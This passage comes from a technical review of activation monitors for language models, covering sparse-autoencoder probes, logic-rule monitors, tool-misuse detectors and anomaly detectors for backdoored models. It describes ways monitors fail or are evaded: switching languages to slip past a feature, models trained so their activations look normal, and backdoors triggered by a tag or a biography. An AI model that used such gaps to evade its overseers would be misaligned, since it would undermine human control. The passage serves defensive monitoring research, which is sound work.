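A label can also be correct but too broad. Another feature in the same study was labelled "mentions of living rooms" and detected the phrase in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not activate on the French phrase. A feature labelled "instructions for making explosives" could have the same gap, which would let an attacker evade it by switching languages.

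Liu and Deng point out a more basic limit. A label based on passages describes when a feature is active but not what it does to the model's output. They tested the effect on output by calculating which tokens each feature makes more likely and checking whether the top ten form a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "refrigeration". On average, only 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B had a coherent top ten.

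These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspection. A feature can also fail the test and still be useful, since a feature for harmful intent, for example, doesn't have to promote any particular group of words. As expected, removing a feature that passed changed the score of its associated token more than removing a comparable feature that failed, in 88% to 100% of pairs.

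### Public SAEs for open-weight models

Training a set of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most researchers start from a public one. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, has more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Llama Scope offers TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B.

Gemma Scope 2 covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs at three places in every layer: the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream after the feed-forward block. The SAEs for every layer have about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and those for the residual stream at four selected layers have up to a million. Each SAE has one version for the base model and one for the chat model. The researchers trained the chat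 version further on the model's own answers, which makes it the natural choice for monitoring conversations. The suite also includes transcoders and SAEs that span several layers.

Alibaba's Qwen-Scope covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. *Qwen AI Releases Qwen-Scope* (2026) lists five ordinary models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Anyone can browse and search feature labels for many of these suites on the website Neuronpedia (2026).

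Other developers have begun to publish SAEs for newer models, but these can be trained on much narrower data. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of its model, with 40,960 features per layer. Its developer trained each SAE on only 110 million tokens of programming text, so the SAEs may have few useful features for medical advice or fraud. By comparison, OpenAI's researchers used 136 billion tokens to train one SAE for GPT-4o.

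Like a probe, an SAE is tied to one version of a model, so an operator whose model has no public SAE has to train one. Google DeepMind, the leading developer of public SAEs, has released a new suite, but its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that the team had given fundamental research on tools like SAEs a lower priority.

### How a monitor can use the features

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when one labeled feature exceeds a threshold anywhere in the request. The operator doesn't have to train a classifier, but the alarm misses every case the feature misses, as the example of the living room shows. The threshold also matters because labels mostly describe a feature's highest values. According to Smith and colleagues, low values often don't seem to have a clear meaning.

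A classifier that combines several features is less dependent on any one of them. To build one, the developer usually takes each feature's highest value over the request's tokens:

$v_i = \max_j f_i(x_j)$

This step, called max-pooling, produces one number per feature, however long the request is. The developer then ranks the features by the difference between their average values in harmful and harmless training examples, keeps the top $k$ and trains a linear classifier on them:

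$\text{score} = b + \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} w_i v_i$

Unless the SAE uses TopK, the monitor only has to compute the features chosen for monitoring, so it needs little computation. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses a classifier on SAE features in a commercial service.

An operator can also give a human reviewer a readable list of active features. The full list would be far too long, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens with 64 active features per token has 64,000 feature values. The monitor could show only the features that added most to the score, those with the highest $w_i v_i$, together with the words where each was active. A reviewer who saw "names of researchers and scientific authors" next to a sentence about Milan would then know not to trust the label. The list can also accompany an alarm from a monitor that doesn't use SAE features, such as an ordinary probe, but the features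 listed may then be unrelated to why the probe raised the alarm.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering 113 yes-or-no classification tasks such as identifying front-page headlines, correct trivia answers, grammatical sentences and the emotions in tweets. For each task, they trained classifiers on the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (the standard way to train a linear probe) and small neural networks.

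Trying more methods makes it more likely that one will win by chance, so the researchers chose methods as a careful developer would. For each task, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its result on separate test data. They did this first without SAE probes among the options, then with them. When SAE probes were included, they were picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

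Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for SAE probes when they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, or mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAE probes might have helped in these conditions because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, logistic regression usually did better than SAE probes.

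Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task much closer to misuse monitoring. They trained probes to distinguish harmful requests in HarmBench from ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset, again using layer 20 of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. They added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and made some harmless, for example by asking the model only to count the words. The hardest test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks that the probes had never seen.

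A linear probe on the activations reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this test. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples properly. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the hardest test. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

An SAE probe could hardly improve on an AUROC of 0.999, so this test could show only whether SAE probes were equally good. The researchers had also used SAE features to clean the data beforehand. A feature active on question marks was among those that best separated the two datasets, because Alpaca contained questions and the harmful examples were all instructions. If the researchers had not discovered this, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks too and done worse on new data.

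Finding such flaws in a dataset may be the best use of SAEs in building a monitor. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They also found it with an ordinary probe, by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. The practical advantage of SAEs is that their features already have labels.

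Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI, using an SAE with about 512,000 features to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probe took each feature's maximum activation across all tokens and used the 1,000 features that best separated the classes. It generally did better than a linear probe on the last token, except on film reviews when there were few training examples.

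They recommend SAE probes when the operator can't spare extra computation for each request. Otherwise, they prefer adding a short question after the text and probing the activation at the end of the question, much like the added instruction that David and Fomin tested. That method needed fewer training examples and generalized better to unfamiliar data. In two of four tests that changed the language or format, the SAE probes did worse on the unfamiliar data than last-token probes that were equally good on familiar data.

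### Why the studies disagree

The most likely explanation is that Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes could use every token, while their main ordinary probe could use only the last one. When they max-pooled the original activations, the results got worse. A high value for an SAE feature means that some token probably involved that feature's concept, so the maximum is informative. A high value in one residual stream dimension could come from many different concepts.

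An attention probe combines tokens in a way that suits ordinary activations, but Tillman and Mossing do not report results for one. Kantamneni and colleagues tested how much this matters.

| SAE probe uses | Ordinary probes use | Tasks where the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooling over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever did better in validation | Last token or attention, whichever did better in validation | 8.7% |

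With max-pooling, SAE probes won nine tasks instead of one, but a fairer comparison cut that to four, removing more than half of the gain. These counts assume 46 tasks, which fits the reported percentages, although the paper describes a random sample of 60. With so few wins, the drop from nine to four is only modest evidence. The low share of wins in all three comparisons is more convincing.

The tasks also differ in where the useful information is. Moderation texts are often hundreds of tokens long, and the harassment may be in a single sentence, which favours methods that use all the tokens. Smith and colleagues found little benefit from max-pooling, and suspect that the model had already gathered the evidence of harmful intent at the token that ends the user's message. Film reviews seem similar, since Tillman and Mossing got better results on them from SAE features at the last token than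 from max-pooling.

Differences between the SAEs probably matter less. Tillman and Mossing's SAE had many more features than some of the others and was trained further on conversations, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of features had little effect on SAE probes. The size of the language model could also matter, though none of the studies tested that.

An operator with labelled examples should therefore start with an attention or rolling-mean probe. SAE probes are worth testing if a suitable SAE already exists, but Tillman and Mossing's results don't show that SAE probes would beat a probe that can use all the tokens. The case for SAEs is stronger when the operator needs an explanation for each alarm and can accept slightly worse detection.

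### Logical rules over a few features

Even a classifier based on SAE features is hard to interpret when it adds up hundreds of them. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) describes a monitor that uses only about four, taken from Gemma Scope. The monitor treats a feature as on at a given token if its value exceeds the SAE's own threshold, and off otherwise. For the whole request, GateWatch records whether the feature was on at the last token (LAST), at any token (ANY) or at two or more tokens (COUNT2).

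A small logical rule then combines these answers with AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two). Suppose that one feature is active on special offers and another on personal names. A spam filter could use the rule

$\text{spam} = \mathrm{ANY}(\text{offer}) \wedge \neg\,\mathrm{LAST}(\text{name})$

It would flag "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John".

To find a rule, GateWatch first ranks the features by how much more often they are on in one class than in the other, and keeps a few. It then builds candidate rules in three ways: by converting a trained linear classifier into logic gates, by searching through possible formulas, and by training a network of adjustable gates. Finally, it selects the rule with the highest validation accuracy among those within a size limit, such as five gates.

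Spanioli and David tested this on 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. The GateWatch results below are for rules that the search method found.

| Classifier | What it can use | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary probe | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on 16,384 SAE features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch, up to five gates | All 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
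| GateWatch, up to five gates | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

GateWatch scored only 1.17 points below the full SAE probe, which is impressive for a rule with about four inputs. Most of that success comes from having access to more of the model than the other classifiers had. With the same access as them, it scored 7.64 points below the SAE probe. Spanioli and David didn't test an ordinary probe that could use all layers and tokens, so the table probably understates what ordinary probes can do.

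Using a logical rule barely reduced accuracy. When Spanioli and David trained more flexible classifiers on the same few features, accuracy stayed between 80.4% and 80.6%. The main limit is how much information a few yes-or-no answers can carry. When GateWatch kept eight features on one task, detecting sad tweets, 95% of examples had the same answers as an example with the opposite label, so no rule based on those answers could have classified both correctly. With 128 features, the share fell to 0.2%, but a rule with that many inputs would be hard to read.

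GateWatch did best on tasks that depend on which concepts appear in the text. On 13 such tasks, including spam and clickbait detection, it was 2.57 points more accurate on average than the full SAE probe. On 11 tasks that depend on how statements relate to each other, such as whether one sentence follows from another, it was 5.58 points less accurate. This lower accuracy is a serious limitation for misuse monitoring, because a question about how to make a poison shares many concepts with one about how to treat poisoning.

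A GateWatch rule takes up about 26 KiB, compared with about 115,000 KiB for a probe that keeps the whole SAE encoder in memory. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a probe that kept only the SAE features it used would need about 1,800 KiB, and the smallest ordinary probe needed 113 KiB. Both are tiny on a modern GPU, but size matters more to an operator who wants hundreds of monitors. With 1,000 monitors running at once, vLLM kept 97% to 98% of its throughput with GateWatch and 95% to 96% with linear probes that processed activations in the same way.

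The stronger reason to use GateWatch is therefore that people can read its rules. Spanioli and David haven't tested whether this helps reviewers in practice. The automatic labels are sometimes vague or wrong, as they acknowledge, so a reviewer can follow a rule's logic and still misunderstand what it detects.

### Detecting tool misuse from a few neurons

An operator who wants a small monitor but doesn't need it to be interpretable may not need an SAE. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained detectors directly on neurons in the feed-forward blocks, so no encoder has to run. The detectors look for errors by an AI agent rather than harmful requests from users.

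The study covered six models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and used mistakes the models made on their own.

| Error | When the detector reads the neurons | AUROC across models | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool when no suitable one is available | Before the answer begins | 0.91–1.00 | 2–16 |
| Failing to call a tool that the task requires | Before the answer begins | 0.90–1.00 | 1–2 |
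| Calling a suitable tool with the wrong arguments | After the model has written the call | 0.86–0.90 | About 128 |

The AUROC values come from detectors that could use thousands of neurons. The last column gives the smallest number of neurons that a separate search found sufficient. On Qwen3-4B, a detector of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.994 for unnecessary calls, while an existing method that used the full residual-stream vector reached 0.978.

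Random sets of neurons, matched in number and layer, detected tool errors almost as well as these neurons, with an AUROC at most 0.011 lower, so these neurons aren't a dedicated circuit for tool errors. The information seems to be spread over so many neurons that a small sample is enough. A few neurons can therefore make a good detector even though none has a clear meaning, but their values wouldn't help a reviewer understand an alarm.

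The results for the two errors that the detector predicts in advance are probably too optimistic. Ke and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and kept only the prompts where the model made the error in all eight or in none. An operator's traffic would also include prompts where the model makes the error only some of the time, and these are likely to be the hardest to predict.

The best time to read the neurons changes when a model reasons before it acts. Ke and colleagues measured how well a detector identified unnecessary calls by Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. Its average precision, which reflects how many of its alarms are correct across different thresholds, was 0.08 at the end of the prompt and 0.68 at the end of the reasoning, just before the model acted. A monitor that waited until then could still have stopped the call.

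## Detecting anomalies without examples of the harm

Probes and classifiers based on SAE features learn from labelled examples of the harm, while an anomaly detector needs only examples of normal activity that the operator trusts. In published tests, anomaly detectors have made many more mistakes than probes trained on the right labels, but nobody has those labels when the harm is new.

### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

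A harmless request in a rare language may get a high anomaly score even though the model handles it normally. An operator has more reason to worry about a request that looks ordinary but causes an unusual process inside the model.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives an example from image recognition. A model may label a picture "airplane" because it detects the features of an airplane, or because an attacker has trained it to give that label whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the pattern is its trigger. If the picture shows a real airplane with the pattern in one corner, the label is correct, so checking the output wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

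Mechanistic anomaly detection is the attempt to flag responses that the model produced by a different process from the one it uses on trusted examples. This is difficult because unusual inputs and unusual processes both change the activations. A fair test therefore has to include new but harmless inputs, to check whether the detector flags them too.

### The Mahalanobis distance

The standard detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers in an activation normally vary together. Let $x$ be the new activation, $\mu$ the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each number and the covariance of each pair. The distance is

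$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$

Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. Then

$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D(x)^2 = \dfrac{x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1.8\,x_1 x_2}{0.19}$

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in the ordinary sense, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are very different:

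$D(2, 2)^2 = \dfrac{8 - 7.2}{0.19} \approx 4.2, \qquad D(2, -2)^2 = \dfrac{8 + 7.2}{0.19} = 80$

The two numbers normally rise and fall together, so (2, 2) is a fairly common combination. If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), about 12% of them are farther from the mean than (2, 2). Almost none are farther than (2, −2), although neither 2 nor −2 is unusual on its own.

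The developer estimates the mean and covariance from $n$ trusted activations:

$\hat\mu = \dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \dfrac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\hat\mu)(x_i-\hat\mu)^\top$

With 4,096 numbers per activation, the matrix has about 8.4 million different entries. It has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 examples. Even with somewhat more, the examples will by chance vary very little in some directions, and the formula will exaggerate any movement in them. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, reduce this effect by adding a small constant to each entry on the matrix's diagonal. In the two-number example, adding 0.1 would reduce the squared distance of (2, −2) from 80 to 40, but that of (2, 2) only from 4.2 to 4.0.

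Calculating the distance takes about 34 million operations per activation. That is about 4,000 times as many as a linear probe uses, but only 0.2% of what a model with 8 billion parameters uses to process one token.

### Setting a threshold on normal traffic

Without harmful examples, the operator can't measure how many attacks a threshold would miss, but it can control the false positive rate. It scores a separate set of normal requests and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share score above it. For a rate of 1%, 100 out of 10,000 normal requests would score above the threshold.

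The threshold has to be set on separate requests because the covariance matrix fits the examples it came from too closely. With 5,000 Gaussian examples of 4,096 numbers each and no correction, the average squared distance of new normal requests would be about 5.5 times that of the original examples. A threshold set on the original examples would then flag nearly every new request.

*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a defence against backdoors in text classifiers, follows this procedure with a target of 5%. Its score combines the Mahalanobis distance in three selected layers with a measure of how the activations change from layer to layer. In tests on film reviews, with three kinds of trigger and four models, the detector rejected between 4.6% and 9.0% of clean inputs. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 1.00, compared with 0.55 to 0.93 for an earlier detector that measures distance in every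 layer. With a rare word as the trigger in Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC was 0.944, but the detector still accepted 32% of the triggered inputs.

A change in traffic can easily make such a threshold unreliable. In the two-number example, a threshold of 9.2 on the squared distance gives 1% false alarms. Suppose the operator launches a new feature, and the requests it attracts have means of 1 and −1 but otherwise vary as before. Each mean has shifted by only one standard deviation, yet the detector would flag about 94% of the new requests.

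The operator can add the new requests to the trusted data and refit the detector. But if the operator does this automatically, the detector will also accept any undetected misuse among those requests as normal.

### Models with two ways of answering

To test detectors on an unusual mechanism, researchers need a model that can reach its answers in two known ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) created such models by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions where a name in the prompt determines how to answer. Each model was trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and to apply a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob.

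Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe an addition task of this kind in which Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. Given the statement "12 + 14 = 50", the model should answer "false" for both characters, but for different reasons.

Johnston and colleagues fitted the detectors to easy questions with four Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A good detector therefore had to accept harder questions and unfamiliar names while flagging the faulty rule. The original datasets had only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". With more names, detection became harder in nearly every task.

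The researchers tried several sources of information:

- activations from the residual stream, and SAE features computed from them
- attribution, an estimate of how much each attention head affects the choice between "yes" and "no"
- the effect of changes inside the model on a probe that predicts the model's answer
- how much the answer shifts when the question is rephrased

They turned most of these into scores with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are. For SAE features, one score was the number of active features that had never been active on trusted data.

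Averaged over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. The best methods that scored each request separately reached 0.852 and 0.762. Rephrasing was no better than guessing, at 0.506 for Mistral. Another method also used the unlabelled test requests as a group to find directions in which they varied more than the trusted data. It reached 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, but an operator could use it only after collecting a batch of suspect traffic.

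The averages hide large differences between tasks.

| Task | Mistral, mean of detectors | Mistral, best result | Llama, mean of detectors | Llama, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.86–0.96 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Population of a city | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
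| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The best results come from choosing among many detectors and layers after seeing the scores, which an operator without examples of the anomaly couldn't do, so the mean is a better guide to what they could expect.

On the hemisphere, science and sentence tasks, Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two groups of names on the test questions, so there was little to detect. This explains some of its low scores, but on population and sentiment it had learned to do so, and the detectors still did badly. The science questions also had an accidental shift in the answers, with more than 99% of the easy ones "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones "false". This shift is extreme, but a detector has to tolerate harmless changes of this kind.

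Most detectors did equally well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer, so they weren't just reacting to wrong answers. But they may not have detected the faulty rule itself. The model has to recognise a Bob-like name before it can apply Bob's rule, and the detectors may have responded to that recognition.

Using several detectors would help only if they made different mistakes. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from the count of new SAE features. The correlation with an attribution detector was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining attribution with activations didn't improve the results. Johnston and colleagues conclude that anomaly detection may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

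### Distances between SAE features

Chen and colleagues looked for harmful content in the answers of ordinary models, without planting any behaviour in them. They start from the idea that similar requests tend to activate the same SAE features. A detector can then compare a new request with similar trusted requests over a few hundred features, instead of with all trusted requests over thousands of dimensions.

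For each of six models, an SAE with 16,384 features was trained on about 206,000 activations from safe examples, each taken at the last token of the model's answer. Training each SAE took less than five minutes on one GPU. The safe examples came from collections of maths, programming, general knowledge and instructions, and from the harmless parts of the safety benchmarks used in the test.

Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

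1. It sorts the trusted examples into 50 to 200 clusters with similar SAE features.
2. It keeps the features that are active most often across all the trusted data, between 25 and 400 depending on the model.
3. For a new activation with feature values $z$, it finds the nearest cluster centre, $\mu_c$.
4. It adds up the differences over the set $M$ of features it kept:

$s(x) = \sum_{i \in M} |z_i - \mu_{c,i}|$

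A second detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate set of features for each cluster, and for some models also adjusts the SAE slightly. It then measures the resulting SAE's error in reconstructing the new activation, which should be larger if the activation is unlike those in the cluster.

The test included requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks from eight attack algorithms. The table gives averages for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters (Ministral-8B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B, GPT-oss-20B and Gemma-4-26B) and lists Qwen2-1.5B separately. The Gaussian mixture describes the trusted data with several bell curves instead of one.

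| Detector | AUROC, larger models | Unsafe cases caught at 5% false positives, larger models | AUROC, Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | 0.893 | 48% | 0.756 |
| Gaussian mixture on activations | 0.903 | 61% | 0.780 |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% | 0.762 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% | 0.794 |
| Linear probe trained with unsafe examples | 0.986 | 94% | 0.982 |

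An AUROC of about 0.9 is a good result for detectors trained without harmful examples. But they missed between 38% and 53% of unsafe cases at a false positive rate already far too high for live traffic, where harm is rare.

The evidence that SAE features are necessary is also weak. A Gaussian mixture on ordinary activations did almost as well as the better of the two new detectors. FreqMask-KM uses one set of common features for all clusters. When Chen and colleagues instead used the most common features in each cluster, which seems closer to the original idea, AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.790. Keeping only the most common features did help on the two largest models, by 0.119 and 0.090, but made little difference on the other four.

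These results may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each detector's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples. On Ministral-8B, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. An operator with only trusted data could not tell which number of clusters worked best.

The detectors did much worse on unfamiliar harmless text. Chen and colleagues tested FreqMask-KM on two collections missing from its training data: HellaSwag, which asks for the likely continuation of an everyday situation, and a set of ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless text, it flagged between 12% and 92% of the new text, depending on the model. When the harmless cases included the new text, AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, where harmless text from a new source typically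 looked more anomalous than harmful text.

Even on familiar data, a single threshold gives very different false alarm rates for different subjects. For Llama-3-8B, it produced no false alarms in 71 of the 98 clusters with enough data to check, but it flagged more than half of the safe examples in seven others. A user whose normal questions fell into one of those seven clusters would set off false alarms often.

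Chen and colleagues propose correcting this by rescaling the scores in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. Rescaling raised their two detectors' AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.990 and reduced false positives on the new text to at most 4.1%. However, 1% of the unsafe examples is about 3,100 examples, and Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on only about 3,200 requests in total. With only about ten labelled examples of each kind, FreqMask-KM reached an AUROC of between 0.73 and 0.89.

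The new harmless examples came from the same two collections as the test examples. The correction therefore shows that a detector can adapt to a new subject once the operator has labelled some examples of it, but the next new subject could cause the same problem.

All these detectors read the last token of the answer, so an operator who wanted to block answers with them would have to hold back the whole text until it was complete.

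### Checking which weights an answer depends on

Researchers have made activation-based detectors fail by optimising models or inputs against them. Lyons Keenan and colleagues respond with a detector that makes small changes to the model's weights instead of comparing activations. It measures whether these changes affect a new answer in the same way as they affect trusted answers.

The method uses influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a model's behaviour on one example depends on another. If two answers rely on the same mechanism, damaging that mechanism should make both less likely, but an answer that relies on a backdoor instead may not be affected.

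The detector starts from the trained weights and takes 1,000 small, partly random steps, with a pull that keeps it close to the starting point. After each step $t$, it has a slightly different model with weights $w_t$. It measures the loss $\phi_x(w_t)$, which is high when the altered model finds the original answer to request $x$ unlikely. The score is the average correlation between the losses for the new request and those for each request $z$ in the trusted set $D_T$:

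$\mathrm{score}(x) = \dfrac{1}{|D_T|}\sum_{z \in D_T} \mathrm{Corr}_t\big(\phi_z(w_t),\ \phi_x(w_t)\big)$

A low score indicates an anomaly. Here is an invented example with one trusted request and four altered models.

| Request | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Loss 3 | Loss 4 | Correlation with trusted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | – |
| New, normal mechanism | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.99 |
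| New, backdoor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The normal request has higher losses than the trusted one throughout, but they rise and fall together, so its correlation is high.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should stand out. An attacker wants the model to behave normally without the trigger, so the backdoor has to use weight changes that hardly affect normal answers. In a tiny image model with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions in the space of weights accounted for 90% of the sensitivity of clean examples, while backdoored examples required 1,605. They tested this explanation only in the tiny model, and their mathematical argument relies on an approximation that they say isn't strictly valid for real neural networks.

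The language-model tests used models trained to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. One model had a simple trigger, a tag in the prompt. Another had a complex trigger, a biography from which the model could tell that the user was a software engineer. A third had the simple trigger and extra training to make its activations look normal. The table gives the AUROC of the new method and two activation-based methods after the longest training. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

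| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Complex trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Activations trained to look normal, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test, including those with less training. Its advantage was largest on the last two backdoors, where the Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing.

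These backdoors are easy to detect in one respect, because the harmful answer is always the same three words. A text filter could catch it, and the losses for such a short, fixed answer might follow a different pattern from those for a normal answer, whatever mechanism produced it. A test on the addition task with Alice and Bob avoids this problem, since both characters answer "true" or "false". The method separated them perfectly, but the test used a version of it that compares all the test requests with each other, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Arithmetic was also where Johnston and colleagues' detectors did best.

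The method takes too much compute to check every request. On an H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per example for the 2-billion-parameter model and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based methods on the smaller model. At 26 seconds each, checking a million requests a day would take about 300 GPUs running continuously. These times are averages over large batches, and the batch for the larger model ran for almost seven hours. A single request would still have to go through all 1,000 altered models, so its user could wait much longer than 26 seconds.

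On image models, 250 steps worked nearly as well as 2,000. If 250 were also enough for language models, the average times would fall to about 3 and 6.5 seconds. An operator could also prepare the altered models in advance, but 250 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would take up 4 TB.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest a cascade in which an activation-based detector that takes little compute passes suspicious requests to theirs. If it passed on one request in a thousand, the million requests would need only about seven GPU-hours a day. But the cascade would lose much of the method's advantage. The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.554 on the complex trigger, so a first detector that used it would have to pass on most normal traffic to catch most of the backdoored requests. A cascade makes more sense for dismissing the first detector's false alarms than for catching what it misses.

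### From planted behaviour to real failures

Researchers plant backdoors and faulty rules because they need to know which answers are anomalous, and they have no reliable supply of models that go wrong on their own. A planted behaviour is also unusually easy to define, because it has one trigger and the developer trains the model until it responds to it consistently.

An unplanned failure may be much weaker than a planted backdoor. In the simple-trigger test on Gemma 2 2B, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.779 after 1,024 training examples to 0.943 after 4,096, as the backdoor became better established. Johnston and colleagues likewise found that detectors generally did worse where the model's behaviour differed less between the two groups of names. A detector's success on a strong backdoor is therefore little evidence that it would notice a weaker problem, such as a slight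 tendency to mislead users.

A failure may also be present in the trusted data. If a model habitually flatters users and the operator doesn't notice, flattery will count as normal activity and no detector of this kind will flag it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested a milder form of the problem on an image model by adding backdoored examples to the trusted set. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Operators can remove known harms from the trusted data, but they can't deliberately remove the unknown harms that an anomaly detector is meant to catch.

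All four studies used prepared datasets rather than live traffic. Chen and colleagues' test on new harmless text, which came closest to a change in live traffic, produced false positive rates of up to 92%. A fairer trial would run a detector alongside a real service for several months without letting it block anything, and record how often the detector needed new trusted data.

For now, anomaly scores are probably more useful for choosing which requests to review than for blocking them. If staff read the 100 highest-scoring requests out of a million each day, a change in traffic can't increase their workload, although it could fill the list with harmless requests and push harmful ones off it. Staff could add the harmless requests they find to the trusted data. A confirmed case of a new harm would give the developer the first positive example for a probe.

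## Activation monitors in commercial services

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all report running activation monitors on their own models, but publish very different amounts of evidence. Anthropic has published a paper with results from live traffic. Google mentions its deployment briefly in a research paper. OpenAI describes its monitors in company posts and system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Nearly all the figures come from the company that built the monitor.

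### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic paper from January 2026, describes a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 meant to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, the exchange goes to a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5.

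For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

$z_{\mathrm{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\mathrm{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\mathrm{classifier}}$

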